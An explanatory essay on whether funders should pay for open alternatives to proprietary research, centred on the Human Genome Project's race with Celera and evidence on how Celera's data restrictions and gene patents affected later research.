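# Funding open alternatives to private research: the human genome, drug targets, open-source security and AI alignment

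## What makes research open or proprietary

When a company has a useful scientific result, or will soon have one, and plans to control who may use it, a foundation or government can fund an open alternative. This is a result, dataset or tool that anyone may use. Funders have had to decide whether to pay for open alternatives in genetics, drug discovery and software, and some now face the same decision in AI safety research.

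Publicly funding an open alternative to private research looks wasteful because it pays for the same result twice, and it may deter a company that would have done the work without public money. But a result does more good when everyone can build on it, and the extra good may be worth the price. Which consideration matters more depends on the facts, and three cases are documented well enough to examine.

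The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, aimed to read all human DNA and place the results in the public domain, where nobody owns them and anyone may use them without permission or payment. In May 1998, a new company, Celera, formed under the scientist Craig Venter to read the genome on its own within three years (Williams 2010, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*).

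The Structural Genomics Consortium works out the shapes of proteins that matter for medicine and releases them without patents. Charities, governments and competing drug companies fund it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brings together companies that depend on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and OpenSSF's associated project Alpha-Omega pays for security work on it.

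A gene is a stretch of DNA, which is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, written as A, C, G and T. The order of the bases is the DNA sequence, and sequencing a genome means working out that order for all of an organism's DNA. Williams counts 27,882 known human genes, with a median length of around 17,000 bases. The cell copies a gene's sequence into a messenger molecule, mRNA, and uses this copy to make a particular protein. Proteins carry out functions throughout the body, and each one folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its protein structure. Most drugs work by fitting somewhere on a protein, so knowing its structure helps chemists design them.

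Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs publish some of this work and keep some private. For the private work, a funder again has to decide whether to fund an open alternative.

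### Why anyone fences off knowledge

A thousand laboratories can use the same DNA sequence at once without leaving less of it for anyone else, whereas only one person can eat a given grain of rice. Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting one candle from another. The borrower "receives light without darkening me", he wrote, in a line Stiglitz quotes in *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*.

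Economists call goods of this kind non-rival. A good is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from using it, as with a street light. A good with both properties is a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that this definition has little to do with whether a government or a private firm supplies the good.

Knowledge is always non-rival, but whether it is excludable depends on the law and on what its holder does with it. The same encyclopedia lists scientific ideas, except patented ones, among the public goods. Goods that many people can use at once but that someone can withhold, such as a film in a cinema, are called club goods, and they include proprietary data. Exclusion means keeping others from using a result, whether by patent, contract or secrecy. A funder who pays for an open version removes the exclusion without changing the knowledge.

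Access to research is restricted, even when one more user costs nothing, because somebody has to pay for the work. The encyclopedia gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. Together they value it at 200, so it ought to exist, and if they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays, Bob gets 100 by not contributing and only 25 by contributing. If she doesn't pay, he gets 0 by not contributing and −50 by paying for the station alone. He does better by keeping his money either way, and Sally is in the same position, so if both are self-interested, the station never gets built, which is known as the free-rider problem.

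Companies can address this problem by excluding others from using their results. Williams gives the standard reasoning that competitive markets may reward innovation too little because ideas are public goods, and that patents and copyrights let a firm capture more of its research's value to society. But exclusion harms people who could have used the result without depriving anyone else of it. It may also prevent some of them from doing follow-on research, meaning later research and products that build on the earlier result. Public and charitable funding is another solution. A foundation that funds an open result voluntarily takes Sally's role because its purpose is to benefit Bob and everyone else.

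### Patents, contracts and secrets

Of the barriers that make research proprietary, a patent is the hardest to get around. The US patent office (USPTO) describes it as a right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the date of the application. The best-known example from genetics is Myriad Genetics, which discovered the location and sequence of BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes whose mutations can sharply raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. According to Justia's summary of the resulting lawsuit, *Assoc. for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* (2013), Myriad's patents would have given it the exclusive right to isolate any individual's BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes. SCOTUSblog's *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* reports that the Supreme Court held unanimously in June 2013 that isolating a naturally occurring piece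 of DNA does not make it patentable. A synthetic version, cDNA, remained eligible for a patent.

Contracts work on a smaller scale. In the 1990s a company called ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It charged businesses more than the public, who paid about $150 under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap version and resold the listings on the internet. In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg*, the appeals court held him to the licence (Easterbrook, 1996). Judge Easterbrook also made a decent argument for this sort of exclusion. If ProCD had to charge everyone the same price, that price would rise well above $150, and a private customer who valued the listings at $200 might not buy them. But he was equally clear that a contract generally affects only the people who agree to it, so everybody else was still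 free to copy the same 3,000 phone books and build a rival product.

The oldest way to make research proprietary is to keep it secret. In the first half of the seventeenth century, a member of the Chamberlen family invented a forceps for difficult births, and according to White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, the family refused to reveal it. The instrument became generally known only in the first half of the eighteenth century, after other practitioners had introduced their own, so most midwives and surgeons went without it for about a hundred years. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, dates the first published description to 1733, in a book by Edmund Chapman.

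Modern law protects trade secrets on three conditions, according to a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The information must not be generally known in the trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The holder does not have to register the secret, and the protection has no fixed term. Protection also extends to knowledge of what failed, since a competitor could use that knowledge to save the time and money of trying the same thing. Pooley (2013), in *Trade Secrets*, writes that businesses rely on secrecy more than on any other form of protection.

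For a funder, the practical difference between trade secrets, contracts and patents is what happens when somebody else publishes the same result. According to WIPO's guide, trade secret protection ends if a competitor creates the information independently and publishes it. A contract still binds the people who made it, but it loses most of its commercial value because new customers can get the same thing elsewhere. A patent survives, and it binds even someone who arrived at the same invention without knowing about the patent, so users of an open version might infringe it. Publishing a result after a patent's filing date does very little against the patent, but anyone may ask the USPTO to re-examine a patent in light of earlier printed publications, so a funder worried about patents has a good reason to publish first.

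Instead of repeating private research, a funder can try to buy it. This is an old idea. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes a petition found among the Chamberlen papers, which hinted that the family would disclose its secret, the forceps, if the House of Commons granted it money. Williams mentions a modern form, the patent buyout that the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1998, in which a public body pays the owner a fee and places the invention in the public domain. A buyout needs a willing seller. Cook-Deegan (2006), in *The science commons in health research*, thought the companies that were sequencing human genes in the 1990s would probably have refused, because their business plan was to keep the data proprietary until they could patent them. He also expected the price to be embarrassingly high.

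### Open, free of charge, publicly funded

People often treat these three descriptions as the same. Cook-Deegan warns that "open access" can mean no more than permission to look. Anyone can read a patent, for instance, but may still have to pay to use what it describes. Celera's assembled genome was free of charge but not open. Williams notes that anybody could view it on a website or order it on a free disc, provided they agreed not to redistribute or commercialise the data.

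A modest price can also do less harm than a restriction on use. Cook-Deegan gives the example of a free public database of DNA patents at Georgetown University. Its builders used a commercial service that cost subscribers several thousand dollars a year but did not limit what they did with the results.

Public money does not guarantee openness either. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave American grantees and contractors the right, and in Cook-Deegan's reading a mandate, to seek patents on federally funded research. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, itself applied to patent gene fragments that Venter, then one of its scientists, had sequenced. It dropped the attempt in 1994 after a long dispute. A patent claim may cover even a sequence in GenBank, the free public database. Cook-Deegan cites a count of more than 4,000 human DNA sequences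 claimed in US patents.

Private companies can also fund open research. The drug company Merck, for example, paid Washington University to sequence genes for public use. Who paid for a result and what a copy costs are therefore poor guides to whether it is open, which depends on who may use it and for what.

### Four ways an open result can bear on private research

Suppose a funder goes ahead and the result really is open. What it does to private research depends on how the two are related.

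An open alternative may be a substitute, which does the same job as the private version and so takes away its customers. A free database as good as ProCD's would have been a substitute. Critics of public funding worry about substitutes because a company that expects one may decide not to do the research. Economists call the resulting fall in private research crowding out.

A complement has the opposite effect, because it makes the private research or products built on it more valuable. Cook-Deegan thinks this was the usual pattern in genomics, where private research came after public research and drew on it without necessarily giving anything back. The gene-sequencing firms Incyte and Human Genome Sciences regularly used GenBank while withholding their own sequences until a patent issued or they chose to publish. A funder who wants more research to happen needn't mind this much, though it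 may look unfair.

Industry people call research pre-competitive when rival companies all need its results and none expects to gain an edge from them. Sharing the results openly saves the companies the cost of each doing the same work. Companies can fund such research out of self-interest. On Cook-Deegan's account, established firms paid for open science in genomics partly to stop startups from restricting access to knowledge that the firms needed for their own work. Still, each company would prefer that the others paid, which is Bob and Sally's problem again. Companies also decide for themselves where they compete, and Cook-Deegan calls it "foolhardy" to expect industry to contribute to the commons always and consistently.

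Funding upkeep is different because the money maintains a shared resource that already exists and that everyone uses. ProCD's database was expensive to keep current, but the company had sales to cover the expense. Open datasets and open-source software also have running costs, but often no sales. Free-riding is especially easy here because users already have the resource and may not notice that nobody is maintaining it. Decay is a much bigger risk for the funder than the loss of a private competitor.

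A single result can have several of these relations at once, depending on whose research you consider. Public genome data competed directly with what Celera was selling, but they were raw material for drug companies looking for proteins to target.

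## How the Human Genome Project raced Celera to the same result

Drug companies could build on any human genome they could get, but Celera was trying to sell something that the Human Genome Project had promised to give away. That makes the case a fairly clean test of substitution, although the open project came first. Congress had approved about $3 billion over 15 years for the open project, according to WHYY's *25 years later*, and its scientists planned to finish in 2005. When Celera formed in 1998, its founders and backers knew that a free genome was coming, but this didn't crowd them out because they expected to finish years earlier.

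### Daily release

Under a 1992 policy, laboratories in the public project had six months to deposit their maps and sequences in public databases. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda, at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and agreed to release new human sequence every day. The agreement became known as the Bermuda Principles.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a nematode worm. Two of them, John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis, had sequenced the worm's DNA together before moving on to human DNA. In a joint 1995 grant proposal, quoted in the paper, they promised to post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases as soon as they had checked it.

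Their reasons were mostly practical. About twenty centres in six countries ended up sequencing parts of the same genome, and journals published too slowly for each centre to know what the others had finished or how good it was. Daily deposits let everyone see both, which would have been useful even if no company had wanted the genome. They also made patents harder to get, because an earlier publication counts against a later claim. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the scientists were first concerned with quality control and coordination, and began to worry about patents as well when they turned to human genes.

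In *New Paradigms in Industry*, Morgan (2003), who had managed Wellcome's side of the project, calls the Bermuda agreement a grassroots movement that the funding agencies did not impose. He seems right about where it came from, but enforcing it took money. NIH and Wellcome together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, and a funder paying for a tenth of the work could hardly have set such terms. The German research ministry had wanted to give companies three months of advance access to data it paid for. It backed down, according to *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study*, after American and British scientists threatened to leave their German colleagues out. Japan and France also had to make exceptions to their own policies. In the United States, Williams notes, a laboratory that broke the rule could expect black marks on its next grant review.

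### Two ways to read a genome

Sequencing machines could read only several hundred bases at a time, so both sides used shotgun sequencing, in which a laboratory breaks many copies of a DNA molecule at random, reads the fragments, and has a computer join the readings that overlap. A continuous stretch of joined readings is called a contig. If the laboratory reads both ends of a longer fragment, it also knows roughly how far apart those two readings lie, and it can use such pairs to link contigs across gaps into a larger structure called a scaffold. Coverage is the number of times the laboratory has read each base, on average. Even at fivefold coverage, chance leaves some bases unread.

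This is difficult with the human genome because it is full of repeats, near-identical sequences that occur in many places. When two fragments match, the computer may not be able to determine whether they overlap or come from different chromosomes.

The public project dealt with repeats by working in stages, a method called hierarchical shotgun sequencing:

1. Cut the genome into large overlapping pieces of about 170,000 bases and copy each one inside bacteria.
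2. Map where each piece belongs on the chromosomes.
3. Shotgun each piece separately and reassemble it.
4. Join neighbouring pieces where they overlap.

A mistake in step 3 stays inside one piece, whose position is already known. Celera planned to skip the first two steps. In whole-genome shotgun sequencing, the laboratory breaks up the entire genome at once, a computer tries to assemble all the fragments together, and scientists then work out where each scaffold belongs. Francis Collins, who led the American side of the public project, compared the choice to shredding *War and Peace*, which is much easier to restore if you shred and rebuild it one page at a time.

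Experts disagreed about how well Celera's method would work. Waterston, Lander and Sulston recall in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Venter predicted fewer than 5,000 contigs at tenfold coverage, which would have been easy to place. The geneticist Maynard Olson predicted more than 100,000 separate pieces, which would have been far too many. Waterston, Lander and Sulston also put mapping and preparation at only around a tenth of the cost of sequencing, so Celera stood to gain mainly time by skipping them.

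### What Celera sold

Celera started with $300 million from a company that made sequencing machines and expected the genome to cost $200 million to $250 million. Venter promised to release data every three months. When Waterston objected that this was very different from overnight release, Venter answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". The company later quietly dropped the promise, according to *In the Open*, a chapter of Sulston's memoir (2002).

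Celera planned to sell subscriptions to the sequence, along with software for finding and studying the genes in it. Williams reports that drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, while universities and nonprofit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Smaller biotechnology companies paid less than the drug companies but had to share revenue from any drugs they discovered using the data, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*, a digest of press reports from February 2001.

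Academics who used the free version, which Celera published in 2001, could download up to one million bases a week by accepting a licence on the company's website. At that rate, downloading the whole sequence would have taken about 56 years. Anyone who wanted more needed a senior person at their institution to sign a guarantee that the data would not be redistributed.

Companies had to negotiate a licence to use the data commercially. Their scientists could sign a separate agreement to do basic research or check Celera's published claims, but *Realities of data sharing*, written from inside the journal *Science*, describes even this as potentially toxic, because their employer might later struggle to prove that it had developed a product independently. *Realities* says that academics could commercialise their discoveries without owing Celera anything, but Williams writes that any researcher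 with a commercial purpose had to negotiate.

Celera, like the telephone directory company ProCD, relied on contracts because copyright would not protect its data. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1991 that copyright does not cover the facts in a directory, and a DNA sequence is also a list of facts. Without a ban on redistribution, a competitor could have added its own software to Celera's sequence and sold the package. By 1996, Incyte was already selling a database that included public sequences.

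Celera's customers paid millions for data that would soon be free. Venter, quoted by Williams, said that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia Upjohn all knew this when they signed up, but "They didn't want to wait for it." For a company competing to find drug targets, a two-year head start could easily be worth the subscription. Quality mattered too. The *Wall Street Journal* judged Celera's version more accurate, more complete and easier to read than the public one, and reported that Pfizer and other customers had made discoveries they could not have made with the public sequence alone. However, Celera's version included public data, which the company had merged with its own.

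### The public funders respond

Venter announced the venture in May 1998 and told genome scientists about it at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in New York. He suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse. The project's leaders worried that Congress might agree and stop funding them.

Within the same week, Wellcome announced another £110 million over seven years, bringing its total commitment to £205 million. The Sanger Institute's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* says this would raise the Sanger Centre's share of the genome from a sixth to a third. Wellcome also said it was prepared to challenge patents on DNA sequence alone and wanted to discuss sequencing up to half of the genome in Britain.

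Morgan, who flew to Cold Spring Harbor with Sulston to deliver the news, says that Wellcome was already considering doubling its stake "by pure chance" when Celera appeared. Celera therefore can't have prompted the proposal, although people often describe the increase as a charity's attempt to beat a company. The announcement did refer to the new company and its plans to patent sequences, so Celera probably influenced how Wellcome presented the money, and perhaps whether the governors approved it.

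Celera's influence on the timetable is clearer. Later in 1998 the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added a "working draft", due in 2001. The draft would contain gaps and errors, but researchers could use most of the genome before the finished version was ready. In 1999 the project moved the draft's due date forward to spring 2000. The Sanger Institute's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* reports that Wellcome released £48 million for the Sanger Centre over the next 12 months and that the American genome institute awarded more than $80 million to three centres.

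Lauren Linton, who managed the sequencing centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, told WHYY that her laboratory became 20 times faster within months. It then ran out of mapped pieces to sequence, and she urged the project to stop letting mapping delay the sequencing. She argued that the public side had to finish within a year or see the genome patented. Collins eventually agreed to a faster approach, although the sequence the project published in 2001 still relied on mapped pieces.

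### An agreed draw

The two sides also discussed joining forces. According to *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study*, the public project was at one point willing to give Celera a year of protection for jointly produced data, but Celera held out for three to five years. Wellcome then released a letter that ended the talks.

The following week, on 14 March 2000, President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair issued a joint statement praising the public project for releasing its data. The press misread it as an attack on gene patents, and Celera's shares fell by 21%. The fall shows how much investors cared about patents, but it shows little about whether they thought free data would ruin the subscription business, since the public project had been releasing data daily for years.

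Collins and Venter met that spring over pizza in a colleague's basement and began working towards a truce. On 26 June 2000 they stood beside Clinton at the White House and announced that both teams had decoded the genome. Jim Kent, a graduate student in California, had written the program that assembled the public project's data, and it first ran successfully only four days before the ceremony. Sulston later complained that both sides had stretched their definitions to call the draft complete.

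They had also planned to publish together in *Science*, but the journal agreed to let Celera keep its data on its own website, under the company's conditions. The editors thought a company had a right to protect its investment. Their view had some merit, since Celera might otherwise have published nothing. But Sulston feared a "balkanization" of the genome, in which biologists would have to search one private collection after another and could never combine them. Biologists who wanted to analyse the whole genome needed to copy and merge the data, so a licence to look at them was of limited use. The public project took its paper to *Nature*, and both papers appeared in February 2001.

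Celera's sequencing stopped there. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft, so subscribers no longer needed Celera for them. The project declared the genome complete in April 2003 (Ramakrishnan 2026, *J. Craig Venter, who won the race to sequence the human genome*). Venter left Celera, which turned to developing drugs and other products, and its human sequence went into GenBank in 2005. Williams estimates that Celera's temporary restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent.

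Celera's business of selling raw sequence therefore lost to the public substitute, but the public project did not necessarily ruin the whole company. Celera had always planned to do in-house research and patent genes as well, although most of its patent applications failed. Other companies that sold genome data also moved into drugs.

### Whether Celera depended on the public data

The public project posted its data every night, so Celera could use them, and Venter had said from the start that he would. Collins called this a breach of scientific ethics, but the head of the American centre that ran GenBank replied that free use was the purpose of depositing the data. The scientists mainly argued over how much Celera had relied on the public data, and whether it had sequenced the genome independently at all.

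In 2002 Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, the head of the Whitehead centre, argued in the journal *PNAS* that Celera's assemblies had relied on the public project's data. All three were leaders of that project and had a stake in the answer. Celera had read the genome about five times over but had never published an assembly that used only those readings. It had cut the public sequences by computer into artificial readings of 550 bases and fed these to its assembly program along with its own data. Real fragments fall at random and leave gaps, but each artificial reading overlapped the next by exactly half, so the three argued that the program could simply put the public sequences back together. Celera's second assembly, which produced all the biological findings in its paper, also used the public project's mapped pieces to sort its readings into 3,845 groups.

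In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera that they had cut up 677,708 separate, unordered contigs, many of them short and containing errors, and had not used the public project's finished assembly. They said Celera's own paired reads had then put everything in order over long distances.

Both sides ran simulations. The critics used chromosome 22 because the public project had already finished it. Myers and colleagues objected that the chromosome made up only 1% of the genome and that its sequence was unusually clean. With real draft data, an assembly program has to accept imperfect matches, which makes it confuse far more repeats. Half of the assembled sequence lay in contigs at least as long as the length given in the table, so a higher number means a better reconstruction.

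| Simulated data | Run by | Length in bases |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, evenly cut, twofold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 |
| Chromosome 22, random readings, twofold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | about 2,000 |
| Chromosome 22, random readings, fivefold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 |
| Chromosome 22, evenly cut, only perfect matches accepted | Myers and colleagues | 2,488,500 |
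| Chromosome 22, evenly cut, 94% matches accepted | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 |
| Chromosome 22 among all the public data, 94% matches accepted | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 |
| All the public data, evenly cut, 94% matches accepted | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 |

The bottom rows are good evidence against the claim that Celera's program would automatically have rebuilt the public genome. Celera's assembly was also a real achievement, with half of its sequence in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million bases, compared with 0.27 million for the public version. But Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their assemblies was a completely "pure" use of the whole-genome method, and they did not produce an assembly from Celera's data alone.

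Whether Celera or the public project supplied more of the data in Celera's assemblies depends on how you count it. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* claims that most of it came from the public project. That is true if you count everything the public project had read, which was 7.5-fold coverage against Celera's 5.1-fold. But Celera cut the public data into artificial reads that amounted to only 2.9-fold coverage, a little over a third of the total.

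The argument continued for years. Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003), in *The independence of our genome assemblies*, rejected the suggestion that Celera had merely refined the public sequence. In 2004 a team that included Venter compared a whole-genome assembly from 2001 with the nearly complete public sequence and found that the two agreed on order and orientation for 97% of it. Venter told Holding (2004) that he hoped this would end "all this whining". This agreement is decent evidence that Celera's method could work. Waterston and colleagues had never ruled that out, but had complained that the 2001 paper did not show it.

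Celera said that using public data had saved it time and about $60 million, roughly a quarter of its original estimate for the whole job. The public project was therefore cutting its competitor's costs while undermining its sales. Little data went the other way. Sulston writes that the ban on redistributing Celera's sequence meant a public laboratory could not even look at it without risking a lawsuit. Ideas were harder to restrict, and California Healthline cites a *New York Times* report that the public side copied two of Venter's innovations, a way of linking sequence data and his reliance on heavy computing.

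### Whether Celera sped up the public project

Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said in 2001 that there was "no doubt" the world was getting the genome well before it would have without Venter. The public project did bring its completion forward by two years after Celera appeared, and Williams notes that many observers credit Celera with the change. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* describes the project's request for more money and its new priority on a rough draft as responses to the company. Venter thought the project had badly needed the push, and told WHYY that it had been almost a "make work project" for the scientists who made genetic maps.

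The case is weaker than it looks, though, because some of the acceleration was already under way. Morgan says the Wellcome increase was under consideration before anyone there had heard of Celera. Linton had begun to turn the Whitehead centre around by February 1998, three months before Venter's announcement, because its funders were about to cut it for poor performance. Improvements in sequencing machines would probably have helped the public centres anyway.

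Phil Green, a genome scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that the race had been good for science. He set out his criticisms in *Whole-genome disassembly* (2002). In *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, Maher quotes his warning that competition encourages "shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result". The public draft was such a shortcut. Myers and colleagues found an ordering mistake in it every 70,000 bases. But the public project went on to produce the finished sequence, so the lower standard was temporary.

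Celera probably deserves most of the credit for the release of a draft in 2000. Its effect on the completion date is less certain, because nobody knows how far ahead of the 2005 target the public project would have finished anyway. Celera also helped the case for openness, which its founders can't have intended. Mary-Claire King, a geneticist quoted in NEPM's *Craig Venter, pioneering human genome decoder, dies at 79* (2026), says that Venter's showmanship and his interest in patents gave the public scientists an audience for their argument that the genome should belong to everyone.

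### How much was openness and how much was money

The public project's $3 billion and Celera's $300 million cover different work, so the usual comparison between them unfairly makes the open version look ten times as expensive. The $3 billion was the budget for a 15-year programme that also included mapping, new technology and the genomes of five other organisms. The $300 million is what Celera raised, and it covers a draft that relied on some of that earlier work.

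Spending on the public draft alone gives a fairer comparison. Wellcome's £48 million and the American genome institute's $80 million came to about $157 million at the exchange rate of the time, which paid for about a year of work at four of the main centres. Celera estimated that its whole genome would cost $200 million to $250 million. The public figure leaves out the other centres and all earlier spending on maps, so the true cost of the draft was higher. Still, the two drafts seem to have had costs of the same order of magnitude. Much of the rest of the public money went on things that Celera either did not attempt or got for free.

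The public project needed both more money and its open-data rule to provide a substitute for Celera's data. The Bermuda Principles were already in force in May 1998, when the project was on course to finish four years after Celera. More money and a lower initial standard closed the gap. But if the public laboratories had patented their genes, as NIH tried to do with Venter's gene fragments in 1991, or had given companies advance access, as the German ministry wanted, users would have faced two sets of restrictions. Because the funders had settled the data rule two years before Celera existed, every extra pound and dollar bought sequence that anyone could use the next day.

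Morgan asked what would have happened if Wellcome had not been reasonably wealthy by 1998 and there had been no public project. Researchers would probably still have had a human genome by about 2001, since Celera had the money and a method that could work, but they would have had it on Celera's terms, at least for a while. *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study* reports that Venter said he would put the data into GenBank in three years. But he said this when a free version was on the way, and the company did not keep its promise of quarterly releases.

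## What Celera's restrictions cost later research

Celera's restrictions on any one gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene too, in 2002 or 2003, as everyone knew would happen. The restrictions still did more than delay some research by a year or two. Part of the 20 to 30% loss that Williams estimated remained when her data ended in 2009.

### The genes that only Celera had

Williams took the date each gene first appeared in RefSeq, a free database of checked sequences, as the date it was publicly sequenced. She used a published comparison of Celera's genome with the public one to find 1,682 genes that Celera had in 2001 and the public project did not. These were about 6% of the 27,882 known genes.

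For each gene, she counted the scientific papers that linked it to a disease or other trait. She also recorded whether scientists had established such a link, by a looser and a stricter standard of evidence, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene. For example, a 2004 paper tied RAX2, a gene Celera never controlled, to two eye diseases, and by 2009 several laboratories were selling a test for one of them. Company scientists tend to publish less than academics, so a fall in papers could simply mean that more of the work had moved into companies. The tests help check for this because they are visible once on sale, no matter who developed them.

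Ideally, a lottery would have decided which genes went to Celera. The actual process was partly random, because both sides broke up DNA at random and luck helped determine who read a gene first. But part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease. This created what economists call a selection problem, because Celera was more likely to be left with genes that nobody had much reason to study, and these would have attracted fewer papers under any rules.

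Williams counted the papers published on each gene from 1970 to 2000, before most genes had been sequenced. Celera's genes had fewer papers than other genes in every year.

### Celera's genes against other genes

Her simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. The last column of the table shows the gap that remains across all genes after she controls for the year of sequencing and for earlier papers.

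| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes from 2001 | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Link to a trait, looser standard | 40.1% | 56.3% | 15.8 points |
| Link to a trait, stricter standard | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 points |

The controls remove more than half of the gap in papers, so selection was a serious problem. They reduce the gap in links, measured by the looser standard, by much less.

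Williams also uses these gaps to estimate the total number of missing papers and diagnostic tests. The genes first sequenced in 2001 had 8,118 papers in all. If Celera's genes had averaged 2.116 papers each, as the others did, the total would have been 9,592. She rounds the difference down to 1,400 missing papers. By the same method, 245 genes would have had a diagnostic test instead of 204, which makes about 40 missing tests.

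Both totals use the raw averages, so they count selection as harm. Multiplying the gaps in the last column by 1,682 genes gives only about 550 papers and 24 tests. But a model in her appendix that estimates percentage differences with the same controls puts the loss of papers at around 40%, which would bring the total back close to 1,400. The gap in tests falls to 0.8 percentage points in the appendix, or about 13 tests. Her summary figure of 20 to 30% is roughly in the middle of estimates that vary a lot with the outcome and the model.

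### The same gene before and after release

Controls can only deal with differences that somebody has measured. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself, using this equation:

$$Y_{gt} = \delta_g + \gamma_t + \beta C_{gt} + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

Here $Y_{gt}$ is the number of papers on gene $g$ in year $t$, and $C_{gt}$ is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 otherwise. The term $\delta_g$ accounts for permanent differences between genes, such as how interesting they are, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for anything that affects all genes in a given year, such as a change in research funding. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of Celera's control after these adjustments, and $\varepsilon_{gt}$ is noise.

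She estimated that Celera's control reduced the number of papers on a gene by 0.11 a year, which is 45% of the average. It also made a link by the looser standard 8.3 percentage points less likely. Papers increased in the first year after a gene became public and stayed at the higher level. If scientists had been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended, publications should have surged and then dropped, but she saw neither.

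This deals well with selection, but it doesn't separate two changes that happened at once. On the day Celera's terms stopped applying to a gene, the gene also entered the databases that geneticists used in their everyday work. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the licence or the inconvenience of looking elsewhere harmed later research.

### Genes freed in 2002 against genes freed in 2003

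The public project sequenced 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Comparing these two groups leaves out the genes Celera never held, so the comparison isn't biased by the public project having sequenced many of the important genes early. The order in which the project sequenced Celera's genes looks close to accidental. If earlier papers about the genes were unrelated to that order, differences in earlier papers as large as those Williams found would still occur about 17% of the time. The timing is therefore a natural experiment, in which circumstances assign a treatment almost as a researcher would.

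The genes freed in 2002 and those freed in 2003 looked alike in 2001. Papers on each group increased in the year it was released, and after that both groups attracted papers at about the same rate. But the 2003 group never caught up in known links to traits. Williams compared it with the 2002 group one year earlier and found no significant difference in any year, as you would expect if an extra year under Celera's terms permanently set research back by a year.

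Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the gap between the groups is statistically significant only in some years. But this is her most convincing comparison because it depends least on assumptions about which genes were worth studying.

### Why companies didn't simply buy a licence

A company with a good idea for a diagnostic test should in theory have been able to reach a deal with Celera, since both would profit. Williams discusses several reasons why this might have failed. Celera didn't know what a test would cost to develop, so the two sides could easily disagree about a fair split of the profit. Ideally they would have agreed on terms before the company spent any money, but she cites a finding that firms in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agree only 23% of licences that early. The company also had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed genetic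 products itself and could have copied it.

Academics didn't need a commercial licence for basic research, but Celera's terms may still have discouraged them. One scientist told Williams she wasn't sure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. These explanations are all reasonable, but Williams did not test them against one another.

### Gene patents seem to have done less harm

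When the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad in 2013, it argued that patents on natural genes would inhibit later innovation. Celera's restrictions were contracts, so the loss of later research on its genes doesn't show whether the Court was right about patents. Sampat and Williams (2019) tested the Court's claim in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and found that gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation, on average.

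American patent applications must list the DNA sequences they claim in a standard format, so the two economists could match applications to genes. Since November 2000 the patent office has also published most applications that fail. The economists' sample contains 1,545 applications covering 15,524 genes, and 4,858 of those genes ended up in a granted patent. They looked at later papers, diagnostic tests and clinical trials of drugs related to each gene.

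With gene patents, selection biases the comparison in the opposite direction, making patents appear to encourage research. Laboratories used 13.6% of patented genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 6.2% of other genes, but the patented genes had already attracted more papers decades before anyone patented them.

Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes that appeared only in failed ones. Before 2001 the two groups had similar numbers of papers and clinical trials, and they did not diverge afterwards. The estimates generally rule out changes of more than 5 to 15% in either direction, including a loss as large as the one for Celera's genes. The result for diagnostic tests is slightly less clear, since patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to have one, against an average of 12%.

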